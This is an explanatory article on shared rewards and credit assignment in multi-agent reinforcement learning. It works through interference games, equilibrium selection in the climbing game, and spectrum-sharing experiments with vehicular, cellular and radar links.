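# Shared Rewards and Credit Assignment for Learning Agents That Interfere with One Another

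## How learning agents interfere on a shared channel

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Often several such programs act in the same place at once. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give warehouse robots, self-driving cars and automated traders as examples. When programs share a limited resource, such as a radio band or a road, one program's use leaves less for the others, which is called interference. A program that learns only from its own results has no incentive to limit the interference it causes, so the group can do far worse than it could.

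A designer can address the problem by changing the programs' rewards. Let G, the system objective, be the single number by which the designer judges the whole system, such as the total data rate of all the radios in a building. If every program receives G as its reward, instead of a reward for its own results, the programs have a shared reward and their goals no longer conflict. But G doesn't show how much each program contributed to it, and working that out is called credit assignment. Both ideas rely on a few terms from reinforcement learning, and the conflict can be calculated exactly using the arithmetic of radio.

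### Agents, rewards and values

An agent is a program that chooses actions and learns from the rewards that follow. At each step, it receives an observation, which is the information it gets about its environment, and picks an action. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions using a policy, a rule that sets the probability of each action given what the agent has observed so far.

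In *Federated Agentic AI for Interference-Aware Adaptive Spectrum Coordination*, Baziza Paz, Cohen and Cohen (2026) simulated several wireless networks that share a band of partly overlapping channels. One learning agent manages each network and chooses its channel. The agent observes which channel the network occupies now and, for every channel, the fraction of the network's users whose reception would clear a quality threshold there. If at least 90% of users clear the threshold on the chosen channel, the reward is 4. Otherwise it lies between −1 and 1, depending on how that channel ranks among those available. Staying on the same channel multiplies a positive reward by 1.1, because every switch interrupts traffic. This is an own reward, meaning it measures only how well the agent receiving it is doing.

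A channel change can look good at first and turn out badly once the neighbouring networks have reacted to it, so the latest reward alone is a poor guide. What the agent tries to maximize is the return, the sum of its rewards from a given moment on. In the simulations of Baziza Paz and colleagues a run lasts 20 decisions, which puts the highest possible total at 20 × 4 × 1.1 = 88. For tasks with no fixed end, designers usually make later rewards count for less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

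return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.95, a reward 14 steps away counts for about half as much as the same reward now.

The action value Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and follows its policy afterwards. An agent that had the correct values for the best policy could simply pick the action with the highest one. In practice it has to estimate them. Q-learning, a standard method, corrects the estimate after every step:

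Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The bracketed term is the difference between the new evidence and the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets what fraction of that difference the agent adds to the old estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one, because an action it never tries keeps its initial estimate.

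### Several agents with partial views

Once there are several agents, what happens next depends on all their actions together, and each agent usually observes only part of the scene. The standard model for a team in this position is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) writes it in one line:

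⟨I, {Aᵢ}, S, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩

I is the set of agents, Aᵢ is the set of actions available to agent i, and S is the set of world states. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and all agents' actions. R is the reward. Oᵢ is the set of observations agent i can receive, and O gives their probabilities. H is the number of steps and γ is the discount factor; most models need only one of them. A solution is a joint policy, made up of one policy for each agent that may use only that agent's own history of observations.

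Every agent receives the single reward R in that line. If each agent i has its own reward function Rᵢ instead, the model becomes what Albrecht and colleagues call a partially observable stochastic game. The radio agents described above fit this second model. Their designers judge the system by the average reception quality across all networks, subject to a minimum for each, yet each agent learns from its own reward. A designer can therefore turn competing agents into a team by replacing their separate rewards with a shared one, without changing the radios, the observations or the available actions.

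### One sender's power is another receiver's noise

A receiver picks up everything that arrives on its channel. The signal from its own sender comes in with some power S. Transmissions meant for other receivers come in too, with total power I, and the receiver's electronics add thermal noise of power N. A receiver that makes no attempt to decode the other transmissions treats them as more noise. What matters for its reception is then the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio:

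SINR = S / (N + I)

The ratio fixes how much data can get through. Chan, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2022), in *The Extremal GDoF Gain of Optimal versus Binary Power Control*, use the standard formula:

rate = log₂(1 + SINR)

The rate is in bits per second per hertz of bandwidth, so a rate of 1 on a 20-megahertz channel means 20 million bits per second. Because of the logarithm, doubling a high SINR adds only about 1 bit per second per hertz, so a sender whose signal is already strong gains little from more power.

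A sender that turns up its power raises S at its own receiver and I at every other receiver within range. Its own rate reflects only the first effect. Changing channel does not always prevent the harm. In the system of Baziza Paz and colleagues, power leaks between overlapping channels, though generally less when they are farther apart in frequency.

### Two links on one channel

*Shannon Meets Nash on the Interference Channel* (Berry and Tse, 2010) notes that two interfering links, each a sender and its receiver, are the simplest case of independent users competing for a shared resource. Suppose both links use the same channel, and each sender either transmits at full power or is off. The noise power is 1, and each sender's signal reaches both receivers with power 10, so the interference is as strong as the intended signal.

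A link that transmits alone has an SINR of 10/1 and a rate of log₂ 11 = 3.46. When both transmit, each has an SINR of 10/(1 + 10) = 0.91 and a rate of log₂ 1.91 = 0.93. A silent link has a rate of 0. Each cell in the table gives the rate of link 1, then the rate of link 2.

| | Link 2 off | Link 2 on |
|---|---|---|
| **Link 1 off** | 0, 0 | 0, 3.46 |
| **Link 1 on** | 3.46, 0 | 0.93, 0.93 |

Now suppose each link's reward is its own rate. Link 1 gets 0 by staying silent. By transmitting, it gets 3.46 if link 2 is silent and 0.93 if link 2 transmits. Link 1 therefore does better by transmitting whatever link 2 does, and by symmetry the same holds for link 2. Both transmit, for a total rate of 1.87, although one link alone would have carried 3.46. The link that joins second gains 0.93 and reduces the other's rate by 2.53.

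The outcome in which both are on is an equilibrium: a set of choices from which no single agent gains by changing its own choice alone. It is also the only one in the table, since in every other cell a silent link could do better by switching on. The mathematician John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided the players may choose at random. His theorem promises stability and nothing about quality. (If both links received the total rate as their reward, silence would become the better reply to a link that is already transmitting.)

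Both links could gain from the better result of 3.46, even though it gives one of them nothing, by taking turns. Each would transmit half the time and average 1.73, nearly twice what it gets at the equilibrium. No single cell of the table gives both links more than 0.93.

The example also depends little on limiting links to on or off. According to *Cooperative game theory and the Gaussian interference channel* (2007), users who do not cooperate each transmit at full power, so a selfish link that could adjust its power would still choose the maximum. Chan and colleagues, reviewing earlier results, note that on/off control also maximizes the total rate of two links on one channel. They proved that finer control can raise the total rate in larger networks, by a factor of up to 1.5 with three links and 2 with four, and that at high power the largest possible gain grows with the square root of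 the number of links. The networks that reach these limits are unusual, and on/off control comes close to the optimum in simulations of common layouts.

The conflict can be sharper when there are two frequency bands. *Game theory and the frequency selective interference channel* (2009), a tutorial, shows that a prisoner's dilemma can result when two links each divide their power between two bands. In that game, each player has one action that is better for it whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither took it. Suppose the noise in each band is 1, each link's full signal power is 10, and interference arrives at four-tenths of the signal's strength. If each link keeps to its own band, both get 3.46. If one link spreads its power evenly over both bands while the other stays in its own, the first gets 3.58 and the second gets 2.12. If both spread, both get 2.83. Each link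 therefore does better by spreading, whatever the other does, but when both spread they are worse off than if each had kept to its own band.

Both links would therefore do better if neither could spread its power. Rose and Perlaza (2011), in *On the Nash Equilibria in Decentralized Parallel Interference Channels*, found the same pattern in simulation, where two links that could use only one band each always reached more efficient equilibria than two links free to split their power. They connect this result with the Braess paradox in road traffic, in which a new road slows everyone down. Road congestion has the same structure as the radio example because a driver who picks the fastest route bears only a small part of the delay their car causes.

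All of this assumes that receivers treat interference as noise. Berry and Tse dropped that assumption and let both links use any method of encoding and decoding. In a simplified model of the channel, they found that at least one equilibrium always reaches the highest possible total rate. So some of the waste in the table comes from the receivers, not only from selfishness. Still, the table represents ordinary equipment fairly well, because treating interference as noise is simple and robust and is among the most common practices in wireless networks.

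### Why each agent's environment keeps changing

A learning agent does not start with the table. It has to discover the rates by transmitting and seeing what comes back, and what comes back depends on what the other agent has learned so far. Say link 2 transmits with probability p. The average rate that link 1 gets from transmitting is then

3.46(1 − p) + 0.93p = 3.46 − 2.53p

Transmitting is worth 3.21 to link 1 when link 2 transmits with probability p = 0.1, but 1.19 once link 2 has learned to transmit with p = 0.9. The channel, the equipment and link 1's behavior are the same in both cases. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes the general problem, called non-stationarity, in which an agent's expected return can shift while its own policy and the objective environment stay fixed, because other agents have updated their policies.

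In the on/off game, the shift does not change link 1's best action, because transmitting beats silence at every value of p. The shift becomes an obstacle when an agent's best action depends on what the others do. Suppose the two links in the table instead choose between two separate channels, A and B, and each gets 3.46 if they choose differently and 0.93 if they collide. The better channel for link 1 is whichever one link 2 uses less. If both links begin on A and learn at the same pace, their estimates for A both fall, and both may move to B and collide again. Researchers also call this a moving target problem, because each agent is adapting to behaviour that the other is about to change.

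The simplest way to train several agents is to ignore their interference with one another. In independent Q-learning, each agent applies the update rule given earlier to its own observations and rewards, treating the other agents as part of the environment. Albrecht and colleagues report that Wunder, Littman and Babes did an idealized analysis of this method for games with two agents and two actions each. For games built like the on/off table, the analysis predicts that the agents settle at the equilibrium, so the links would learn to jam each other. In a prisoner's dilemma such as the two-band game, the agents may never settle, and in some of these cases their average rewards exceed the equilibrium level.

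In *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (2026), the game among all the agents stays the same, but each round of updates changes the single-agent problem that each agent faces. If the updates are smooth and bounded, the difference between successive problems grows with the learning rate. Smaller learning steps should therefore give agents steadier surroundings but also slow their progress. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), this instability is stronger the less the agents know about each other's policies, which is a disadvantage for radio agents that measure only their own reception.

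The conditions that guarantee a single agent's value estimates will converge are usually not enough when several agents learn at once. Albrecht and colleagues write that all known convergence results for such learners hold only in restricted kinds of game. A shared reward does not remove this difficulty, because the other agents keep learning no matter how they are rewarded.

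## Why a shared reward makes rivals cooperate

A shared reward does remove the conflict of interest between the two links. Suppose the designer gives both links the total rate, G, as their reward and changes nothing else. Each cell of the table then holds one number, which both links receive.

| | Link 2 off | Link 2 on |
|---|---|---|
| **Link 1 off** | 0 | 3.46 |
| **Link 1 on** | 3.46 | 1.87 |

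When both links are on, either of them can raise its reward from 1.87 to 3.46 by switching off. "Both on" was the only equilibrium under own rewards, and now it is not an equilibrium at all. "Both off" fails too, because either link can raise its reward from 0 to 3.46 by switching on. That leaves the two cells with exactly one link on. There the active link would lose 3.46 by stopping, the silent link would lose 1.59 by starting, and the total is the highest in the table. (If the links may choose at random, a third equilibrium exists, in which each transmits 68% of the time and the total averages 2.37, but a slight shift by either link leads away from it.)

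When a link joins second, it gains 0.93 and the other link loses 2.53. A reward based only on the joining link's own rate leaves out that loss, so joining raises the reward. If the reward is the total rate instead, joining lowers it by 1.60.

### One change at a time

The same reasoning holds for any number of agents and any system objective. Let agent i change its action from aᵢ to aᵢ′ while all the others keep theirs, written a₋ᵢ. Because agent i's reward is G itself,

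agent i's gain = G(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = the system's gain

If the agents change their actions one at a time, and only when they gain by it, every change raises G. The group therefore never returns to an earlier set of choices, and because the number of possible sets is finite, the changes must eventually stop. They stop only when no agent can gain by changing its action alone, which is an equilibrium. Every system optimum is also an equilibrium, because no agent can raise G above its maximum.

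*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) places shared-reward problems in the class of exact potential games. In such a game, when one agent changes its action, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's reward. With a shared reward, the potential is G. The on/off game with own rewards also has a potential, which is 0 when both links are off, 3.46 when one is on and 4.39 when both are on. Selfish links that improve one at a time therefore also stop changing eventually, but they maximize a quantity that is of no use to the designer. With a shared reward, the agents' steps increase G instead.

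### When both links move at once

The argument depends on agents changing one at a time. Suppose both links are on and both have learned that switching off raises the total. If both switch off in the same round, the total falls to 0. Both then find that switching on raises the total, and if they again switch together, it returns to 1.87. Links that kept switching together would average a total of 0.93, half of what selfish links carry.

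Chance usually breaks the symmetry. If each link makes its intended change with probability one half, exactly one changes in half of all rounds, so the pair needs two rounds on average to reach 3.46. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, ran a similar game in which two Q-learners received 10 for matching actions and 0 otherwise. The learners coordinated quickly, reaching each of the two good outcomes in about half of 100 trials. The paper also proves that in simple repeated shared-reward games like this one, the learners end up at an equilibrium with a probability that approaches 1. The proof assumes that random exploration fades over time, so that two agents rarely experiment in the same round.

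Equilibrium selection is the problem of which equilibrium a group reaches when several exist. It matters even when all of them are equally good, because, as Garrido-Merchán points out, agents from two separate training runs can each belong to a perfect team and still fail together. In the radio example, one run might end with only link 1 transmitting and another with only link 2. If an engineer combines link 1 from the first run with link 2 from the second, both transmit. With the opposite combination, neither does.

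In *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026), the agents of a team update their policies one after another instead of all at once, and each update takes account of the ones before it. A penalty limits how much each policy can change, because the data come from the old policies and provide little information about very different ones. Under this scheme, the team's expected return improves from one round to the next.

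*Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) adds a limit on how long agents can take turns learning. Its algorithm accepts a new policy only if the estimated return rises by a clear margin. If rewards lie between 0 and r, the return cannot exceed r/(1 − γ). If each update gains at least η, the algorithm can therefore accept at most r/(η(1 − γ)) updates. For r = 1, γ = 0.95 and η = 0.1, that is 200. When the algorithm stops, with high probability no agent can gain more than 2η by changing its policy alone.

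### The climbing game

Agents that share a reward can still get stuck at a bad equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán shows this with two agents who each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 0 if both choose 0, K if both choose 1, and −P if their choices differ. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium, however large K is, because an agent that switches alone lowers the shared reward from 0 to −P.

Claus and Boutilier showed that learning agents can fall into such a trap step by step. In their climbing game, agent 1 picks a row, agent 2 picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

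| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best outcome, 11, requires both agents to choose A, but early in training each agent's partner acts almost at random. Against a random partner, agent 1 gets an average of (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33 from A, −7.67 from B and 3.67 from C. Agent 2's averages are −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67. Both therefore settle on C, which pays 5. Once agent 1 mostly plays C, agent 2 discovers that B pays 6. Once agent 2 mostly plays B, agent 1 discovers that B pays 7. Improvement stops there because an agent that tries A alone gets −30. Claus and Boutilier's learners followed this path, with G rising from 5 to 6 to 7, and stayed at 7.

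Researchers call this error relative overgeneralization. An agent that learns the value of its own actions averages over its partner's actions, so an action that is tolerable with many of them looks better than one that is excellent with only one. For agent 1 to prefer A to C, agent 2 would have to play A about 65% of the time and split the rest evenly between B and C, whereas a random partner plays A a third of the time.

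In a second game by Claus and Boutilier, two outcomes give a reward of 10, a safe one gives 2, and one kind of mismatch brings a penalty. Against a random partner, the actions that can lead to 10 look worse than the safe action once the penalty exceeds 8. Over 100 trials at each penalty size, the share of runs that reached 10 fell as the penalty grew. Even agents that could see each other's actions and learned the value of every joint outcome performed much like the others, because they still weighted those values by how their partner had behaved so far.

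### Optimism about the partner

One remedy is for each agent to value an action by the highest reward it could bring if the partner chose the matching action. In the climbing game, agent 1 would then value A at 11, B at 7 and C at 6. Agent 2 would also rank A first, so both would choose A and reach the best outcome immediately. Claus and Boutilier tried this rule in the penalty game, where it did poorly because two outcomes tie at 10 and the rule gives the agents no way to agree on one. When Claus and Boutilier combined the rule with beliefs about what the partner was likely to do, the agents reached an optimum every time. The two radio links face the same kind of tie, because "on" and "off" could each bring 3.46.

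Agents that cannot see their partner's actions can get a similar effect by changing the Q-learning rule. Hysteretic Q-learning uses a larger learning rate when a result is better than expected than when it is worse. Lenient learning ignores many low rewards early in training, when a partner's random exploration often causes them, and ignores fewer as training goes on. Both methods can go wrong in a noisy environment, because a low reward may reflect a real risk in the action, and an agent that discounts it will overrate risky actions.

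Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, made the degree of optimism adjustable. In a one-step game, their method replaces the plain average of G over the partner's actions with

value = (1/β) log(average of e^(βG))

When β is close to 0, this is the ordinary average, and as β grows it approaches the best case. In the climbing game with a random partner, setting β = 0.2 raises agent 1's value for A from −6.33 to 6.03 and its value for C only from 3.67 to 4.26, so A now has the higher value.

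Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world where the best joint position carried a penalty of 10 if one agent strayed. Ordinary learning mostly settled on a safer, inferior position, while optimistic learning found the best one, though the agents had exact values instead of estimates. In a harder task, two agents had to learn from samples how to tilt a table to keep a ball centered. Over ten runs of each, the best optimistic setting scored 169.2 and ordinary Q-learning scored 167.1, a difference of about 1%. The sample-based algorithm's derivation also assumes an environment without randomness, so the evidence for optimistic learning is weakest when agents must learn from samples in a random environment, as real radios would.

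### Noise and central training

Agents that learn in turn stay at the 7 in the climbing game once they reach it, since no single change improves on it, but occasional mistakes can let them leave. In log-linear learning, one agent at a time revises its action and picks each option with probability proportional to e^(λG), so better actions are more likely but worse ones remain possible. According to Garrido-Merchán, as λ grows and mistakes become rare, play concentrates on the maximum of the potential. Under a shared reward, this maximum is the system optimum.

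The method can be slow. With λ = 1, the agents in the climbing game spend 97% of the long run at the outcome with reward 11, but a pair that starts at the outcome with reward 7 needs about 3,300 revisions on average to get there. With λ = 2, it needs about 2.8 million. The method also requires each agent to know what reward each of its actions would bring against its partner's current action.

A single learner that chooses for both agents avoids the trap, because it compares all nine joint actions and finds the one with a reward of 11. Albrecht and colleagues note that with a shared reward, any single-agent method that reliably finds optimal policies will also find the best joint policy when applied this way. However, the number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents, from 216 for three agents with six actions each to 7,776 for five. The central learner must also send instructions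 to every agent while the system runs, which may be impossible.

Many designers therefore use central training with local execution. The agents train with system-wide information, and then each acts on its own observations. The extra information does not solve equilibrium selection on its own. Albrecht and colleagues trained agents on the climbing game with a central critic, a network that estimates the team's return from everyone's information, and the agents still converged to 7. Pareto actor-critic reached 11. This method trains each agent as if the others will choose whatever is best for that agent, which is a safe assumption when all share one reward. The same contrast appeared in a task where two agents had to collect an item together and were penalized for trying alone. The agents with the ordinary central critic learned never to try. However, Pareto actor-critic has to search over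 the other agents' joint actions, and Albrecht and colleagues say that how to do this for large teams is unresolved.

Even perfect training cannot make up for information that agents lack when they act. Garrido-Merchán describes two rescuers who must each enter one of two doors. A victim is behind one of them, and each rescuer has a private signal that is right 80% of the time. The team scores 10 points if both enter the right door and −10 if both enter the wrong one. A planner who saw both signals could average 6. If the team loses 2 points for splitting up, the rescuers do best by following their own signals, for an average of 5.36. If it loses 20, the best policy they can learn is to ignore their signals, even though these are useful, and always enter the same door, for an average of 0.

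Coordination failures are still an open problem. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) proposes coordinating the actions agents sample during training, and tests in the climbing and penalty games whether more runs then reach the optimum. *QSIM* (2026) also uses the climbing game, and notes that many algorithms still get stuck at safer outcomes. Garrido-Merchán argues that optimism and leniency are best understood as ways to select an equilibrium. On that view, a team stuck at 7 needs a different selection rule, and more data or a larger network will not help.

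### What the designer must control, measure and choose

The argument for shared rewards applies only where every agent has the same reward function. In *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) call this the cooperative setting. They distinguish it from competitive settings, where one agent's gain is another's loss, and mixed settings, where interests partly overlap. To turn a mixed setting into a cooperative one, the designer must control every agent's reward. A company can do this for its own radios, but a neighbor's router may go on maximizing its own rate.

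The designer must also be able to measure G and deliver it to the agents while they learn. For the total rate, this means collecting a reading from every receiver. Du and colleagues describe a variant in which agents keep their reward functions private and work to raise the average, but they then need a way to communicate. Local measures are easier to obtain and to learn from, which is one reason designers use them. Wang, Damani and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams*, give the example of traffic lights that learn to shorten their own queues, although the city judges the system by average travel time. They write that such rewards speed up learning but can make agents selfish. A shared reward removes the selfishness but becomes a noisier guide for each agent as the group grows. Experiments must test how well it works for many radios at once.

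The agents will pursue whatever G the designer chooses. If G is the total rate, it is 3.46 even when one link transmits all the time and the other never does, so the agents have no reason to serve the silent link's users. If G is instead the lower of the two rates, it is 0 with one link on and 0.93 with both on. The best cell in the table is then the one where both links transmit and jam each other, which the total rate discouraged. "Both off" also becomes an equilibrium, because neither link can raise the lower rate alone. If the designer first averages each link's rate over time and then takes the lower average, the best result is for the links to take turns, at 1.73 each.

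## Shared rewards tested on radio spectrum

The on/off game has two links, a fixed channel and four outcomes, whereas a real radio network has many links and signal strengths that can change every millisecond. In *Spectrum Sharing in Vehicular Networks Based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Ye and Li (2019) ran an early test of whether a shared reward produces cooperation under such conditions, with radio links between cars as the agents. They gave every link the same reward, which made the problem fully cooperative, though they wrote that it may look like a competitive game.

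### Cars that reuse a base station's bands

In the simulation, four cars are each connected to a base station by a link that might carry streaming video. Each link has its own frequency band and transmits at a fixed power. Four other links run directly between neighboring cars and carry safety messages, such as a car's position and speed. These car-to-car links must reuse the base-station links' four bands. A car-to-car link that transmits therefore interferes with one base-station link and with any other car-to-car link on the same band.

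The designer wants to maximize the total data rate of the base-station links and have each car-to-car link deliver its message within 100 milliseconds. A central controller is a poor fit because the channels between moving cars change too fast for the base station to collect accurate measurements of them all. Each car-to-car link is therefore an agent that makes its own decision every millisecond.

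For every band, the agent observes how strongly its own signal reaches its receiver and the base station (which measures and broadcasts the latter value), and how strongly the other transmitters' signals reach its receiver. It also observes the current interference at its receiver, how much of its message remains and how much time is left. It then chooses one of the four bands and one of four power levels: about 200, 10 or 3 milliwatts, or effectively off. That gives each agent 16 actions and the group 16⁴ = 65,536 joint actions.

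### One reward for two goals

At every step, all four agents receive the same number:

R = λc × (total rate of the base-station links) + λd × (L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄)

The positive weights λc and λd balance the two goals. Lₖ is the current data rate of car-to-car link k while it still has data to send. Once link k has delivered its message, Lₖ becomes a constant β, the completion bonus. Liang and colleagues set β above the highest rate they saw in a few steps of random transmission, but advise keeping it below twice that rate.

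The bonus rewards a link for finishing early, since each step saved adds β to the sum. Suppose the highest rate is 10 units per step, β is 12 and the message is 60 units long. A link that sends at full speed finishes in 6 steps and collects 94 × 12 = 1,128 in bonuses over the rest of the 100 steps. A link that sends 1 unit per step takes 60 steps and collects only 40 × 12 = 480. Both links also add 60 to the sum while sending.

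An agent that received only its own Lₖ would therefore always try to finish as early as possible. With the shared reward, waiting can be better. If link 1 holds back and finishes 5 steps later, its own part of the sum falls by 60. If the quieter band lets link 2 finish 20 steps sooner, link 2's part rises by 240. With λd at 1, the reward they both receive goes up by 180. An agent whose link has finished also benefits from going silent, because its bonus is fixed and any further transmission would lower the base-station rates.

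Liang and colleagues also considered a simpler reward for delivery, which is 0 until the message has arrived and 1 afterwards. It matches the goal more closely, but in their experience it hindered learning because every action early in an episode received a reward of 0.

### Keeping old experience usable

Each agent has its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each of the 16 actions from the agent's observation. The network learns from random samples of a replay memory, a store of past steps, so it can use each step more than once.

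The memory makes non-stationarity worse because it mixes steps from before and after the other agents changed their behavior. It can therefore hold contradictory evidence about the same action in the same situation.

Liang and colleagues dealt with this by adding a "fingerprint" of two numbers to each observation. These are the current training round and the exploration rate, which is the probability that an agent acts at random. All the agents follow the same schedule, so the numbers roughly indicate how far along the others are in their learning. The network can then learn different values for the same action at different stages of training. A full description of the other agents' policies would be more exact, but it would require every parameter of their networks as input.

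Training ran for 3,000 episodes of 100 milliseconds each, or five minutes of simulated driving. At the start of each episode, the simulator updated the cars' positions and gave each link a full message of two 1,060-byte packets. At each step, all the agents observed, acted and received R, then each stored its observation, action, reward and next observation in its own memory. After the episode, each agent drew a random batch from that memory and adjusted its network to reduce the error in the Q-learning rule. The exploration rate fell from 100% to 2% over the first 2,400 episodes, and the total reward per episode leveled off after about 2,000.

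This is central training with local execution. The agents need R, which depends on every link, only during training. Afterwards, each link keeps the fingerprint at its final values and picks the action that its own network rates highest. Liang and colleagues suggest that the networks might need retraining once a week or once a month, depending on how much the surroundings change.

### What the links achieved

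The agents trained only on two-packet messages, so longer messages tested how well their policies generalized. The trained links delivered every message of one or two packets and nearly every message of three or four. The delivery rate dropped noticeably beyond four packets and stayed above 95% only up to five.

Longer messages also lowered the base-station rates, because the cars transmitted for longer. Even with six-packet messages, the total base-station rate was within 14% of what it would have been with all car-to-car links switched off. An idealized controller that knew every channel and searched all the joint actions at each step delivered every message at every length, so the messages that the learned policies failed to deliver could have been delivered.

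Liang and colleagues examined one episode to see how the links cooperated. Link 4, which had a good channel, sent its data quickly and then stopped transmitting. Link 1 kept its rate low until links 2 and 3, which had weaker channels, had almost finished. Links 2 and 3 took turns transmitting. A shared reward should encourage this behavior, but the researchers chose the episode because the trained links succeeded in it and links acting at random failed, so it shows that the agents could cooperate this way but not how often they did.

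The trained links did better on both goals than two other distributed methods. One chose bands and powers at random, and the other was an earlier learning method in which links update their choices one at a time and all use the same network. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the shared reward, because random links do not learn and the earlier method differs in when links act and how many networks they train. Measuring that effect would require retraining the same four agents with individual rewards and changing nothing else.

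### Three rewards for the same radios

Lu, Zhong and Gursoy (2021), in *Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control in Wireless Interference Networks*, made that kind of comparison. They simulated six links that shared two channels. In each time slot, every link chose a channel and a power level, or stayed silent. It based the choice on its own recent actions and on short reports of signal quality from its own receiver. Lu and colleagues then trained the same kind of agent with three different rewards:

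- the link's own rate
- the total rate of all six links
- the sum of the logarithms of the six rates

The third reward favors an even division because a link that gets almost nothing sharply lowers the sum of the logarithms of the rates. Rates of 3 and 0.1 have a higher total than rates of 1 and 1, but their natural logarithms sum to −1.20, compared with 0 for the even pair.

| Reward | Result for total rate | Result for sum of log rates |
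|---|---|---|
| Own rate | Second | Close to the best |
| Total rate | Best, about 90% of the benchmark | Worst |
| Sum of log rates | Worst | Best |

The benchmark tried all 64 ways to assign six links to two channels and used an optimization algorithm to set the powers for each assignment. Unlike the agents, it needed the strength of every signal at every receiver.

Each shared reward produced the best result on the measure it was built from. Links that learned from the total rate carried more data than links that learned from their own rates, as the two-link table predicts. Lu and colleagues give a figure only for the total-rate result and describe the loss when links learn from their own rewards as "some performance degradation", so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. They found similar trends with a second learning method.

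Own rewards came close to the best result on the logarithmic measure because competition keeps every link transmitting, as in the two-link table. The total-rate reward can encourage some links to use little power or stop transmitting, which may be unfair to those links.

The results have two limits. Lu and colleagues drew the channel strengths at random only once, so the ranking may depend on that draw. All six links also used copies of one network trained on their pooled experience, so even the links with their own rewards were less independent than radios from six rival companies would be.

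Lu and colleagues consider it more practical in large networks to reward each link for its own performance, because no central unit then has to collect the rates and the links don't have to listen to one another's receivers.

### Who trains the agents

Lu and colleagues also varied where the learning took place, keeping the total rate as the reward. In central training, all six links uploaded their experience to one unit, which trained a single network and sent each link a copy. In distributed training, each link trained its own network on its own experience.

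The separately trained links reached the highest total rate during training, when the channels were fixed. When Lu and colleagues then let the channels drift, these links had trouble adapting, but the centrally trained ones did not. Both groups had the same shared reward, so the reward alone did not determine how well the policies worked in new conditions. A likely reason is that the central network had learned from the situations of six links, while each separate network had learned from only one.

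A third arrangement, called federated learning, avoids uploading the experience. Each link trains its own network locally, and a central unit periodically averages the networks' parameters and sends the result back. In the leaner of two versions, two of the six links trained at a time, and the central unit averaged their networks every 100 slots. The links adapted to the drifting channels about as well as the centrally trained ones and exchanged about 61% as much digital data, but took roughly three times as long to converge.

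Central training can also use a central critic, like the one tested on the climbing game. *Multi-agent deep reinforcement learning (MADRL) meets multi-user MIMO systems* (Lee and Jeong, 2021) simulates two base stations with several antennas, each serving one phone on the same frequency. Each station chose how to distribute its signal over its antennas, which determined how much power reached its own phone and how much reached the other. One critic received both stations' channel measurements and actions during training, but in use each station relied only on its own measurements.

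This division of labor suits cellular equipment. The critic can wait for data to arrive over ordinary connections between sites, but a station must form its signal almost immediately. The stations shared a weighted reward,

r = αr₁ + (1 − α)r₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the two phones' rates. With α at 1/2, the reward ranks outcomes by their total rate. With α at 2/3, one unit of rate for the first phone counts as much as two for the second. By choosing α, the designer selects one point among the efficient pairs of rates, those where neither phone can gain unless the other loses. Lee and Jeong report that the stations learned nearly optimal choices.

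### When own rewards are enough

Shared rewards are not always necessary. Baziza Paz and colleagues trained agents that each pick a channel for a whole network. Each agent learned from its own rewards, and the agents' models were periodically averaged. The researchers scored each result by averaging the mean reception quality across networks with the reception quality of the worst-served network. With up to seven networks on ten channels, the agents scored about 0.98, against 0.99 for a centrally trained benchmark. With eight to fifteen networks, more than the agents had met in training, the agents scored about 0.85 and the benchmark about 0.86. A simple rule that moved to a neighboring channel whenever it was clearly better scored 0.62.

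Much of this is probably because the agents were choosing channels. When there are enough channels, an agent looking for a quiet one usually avoids interfering with the others too. The conflict is sharper over power, because a selfish link always gains by transmitting more strongly. The results for own rewards are therefore weaker evidence about networks whose agents also control their power.

Elliott, Metcalf and Habibi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing*, tested own rewards on radars that share a 100-megahertz band. Each radar chose the center and width of the slice in which it transmitted. A wider slice lets a radar measure distance more finely, but leaves less room for the others. All the radars had the same reward formula, but each received only its own result:

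reward = clean bandwidth − 30.3 × colliding bandwidth − smaller penalties

One megahertz of collision thus cancels the gain from about 30 megahertz of clean transmission. Because the reward penalizes interference, even a self-interested radar has a reason to keep away from others. The smaller penalties apply when a radar changes its slice, which blurs its measurement of a target's speed, and when it listens in a slice that another user occupies. If a radar transmits in a slice that another has already claimed, only the newcomer receives the collision penalty, even when their pulses do not coincide.

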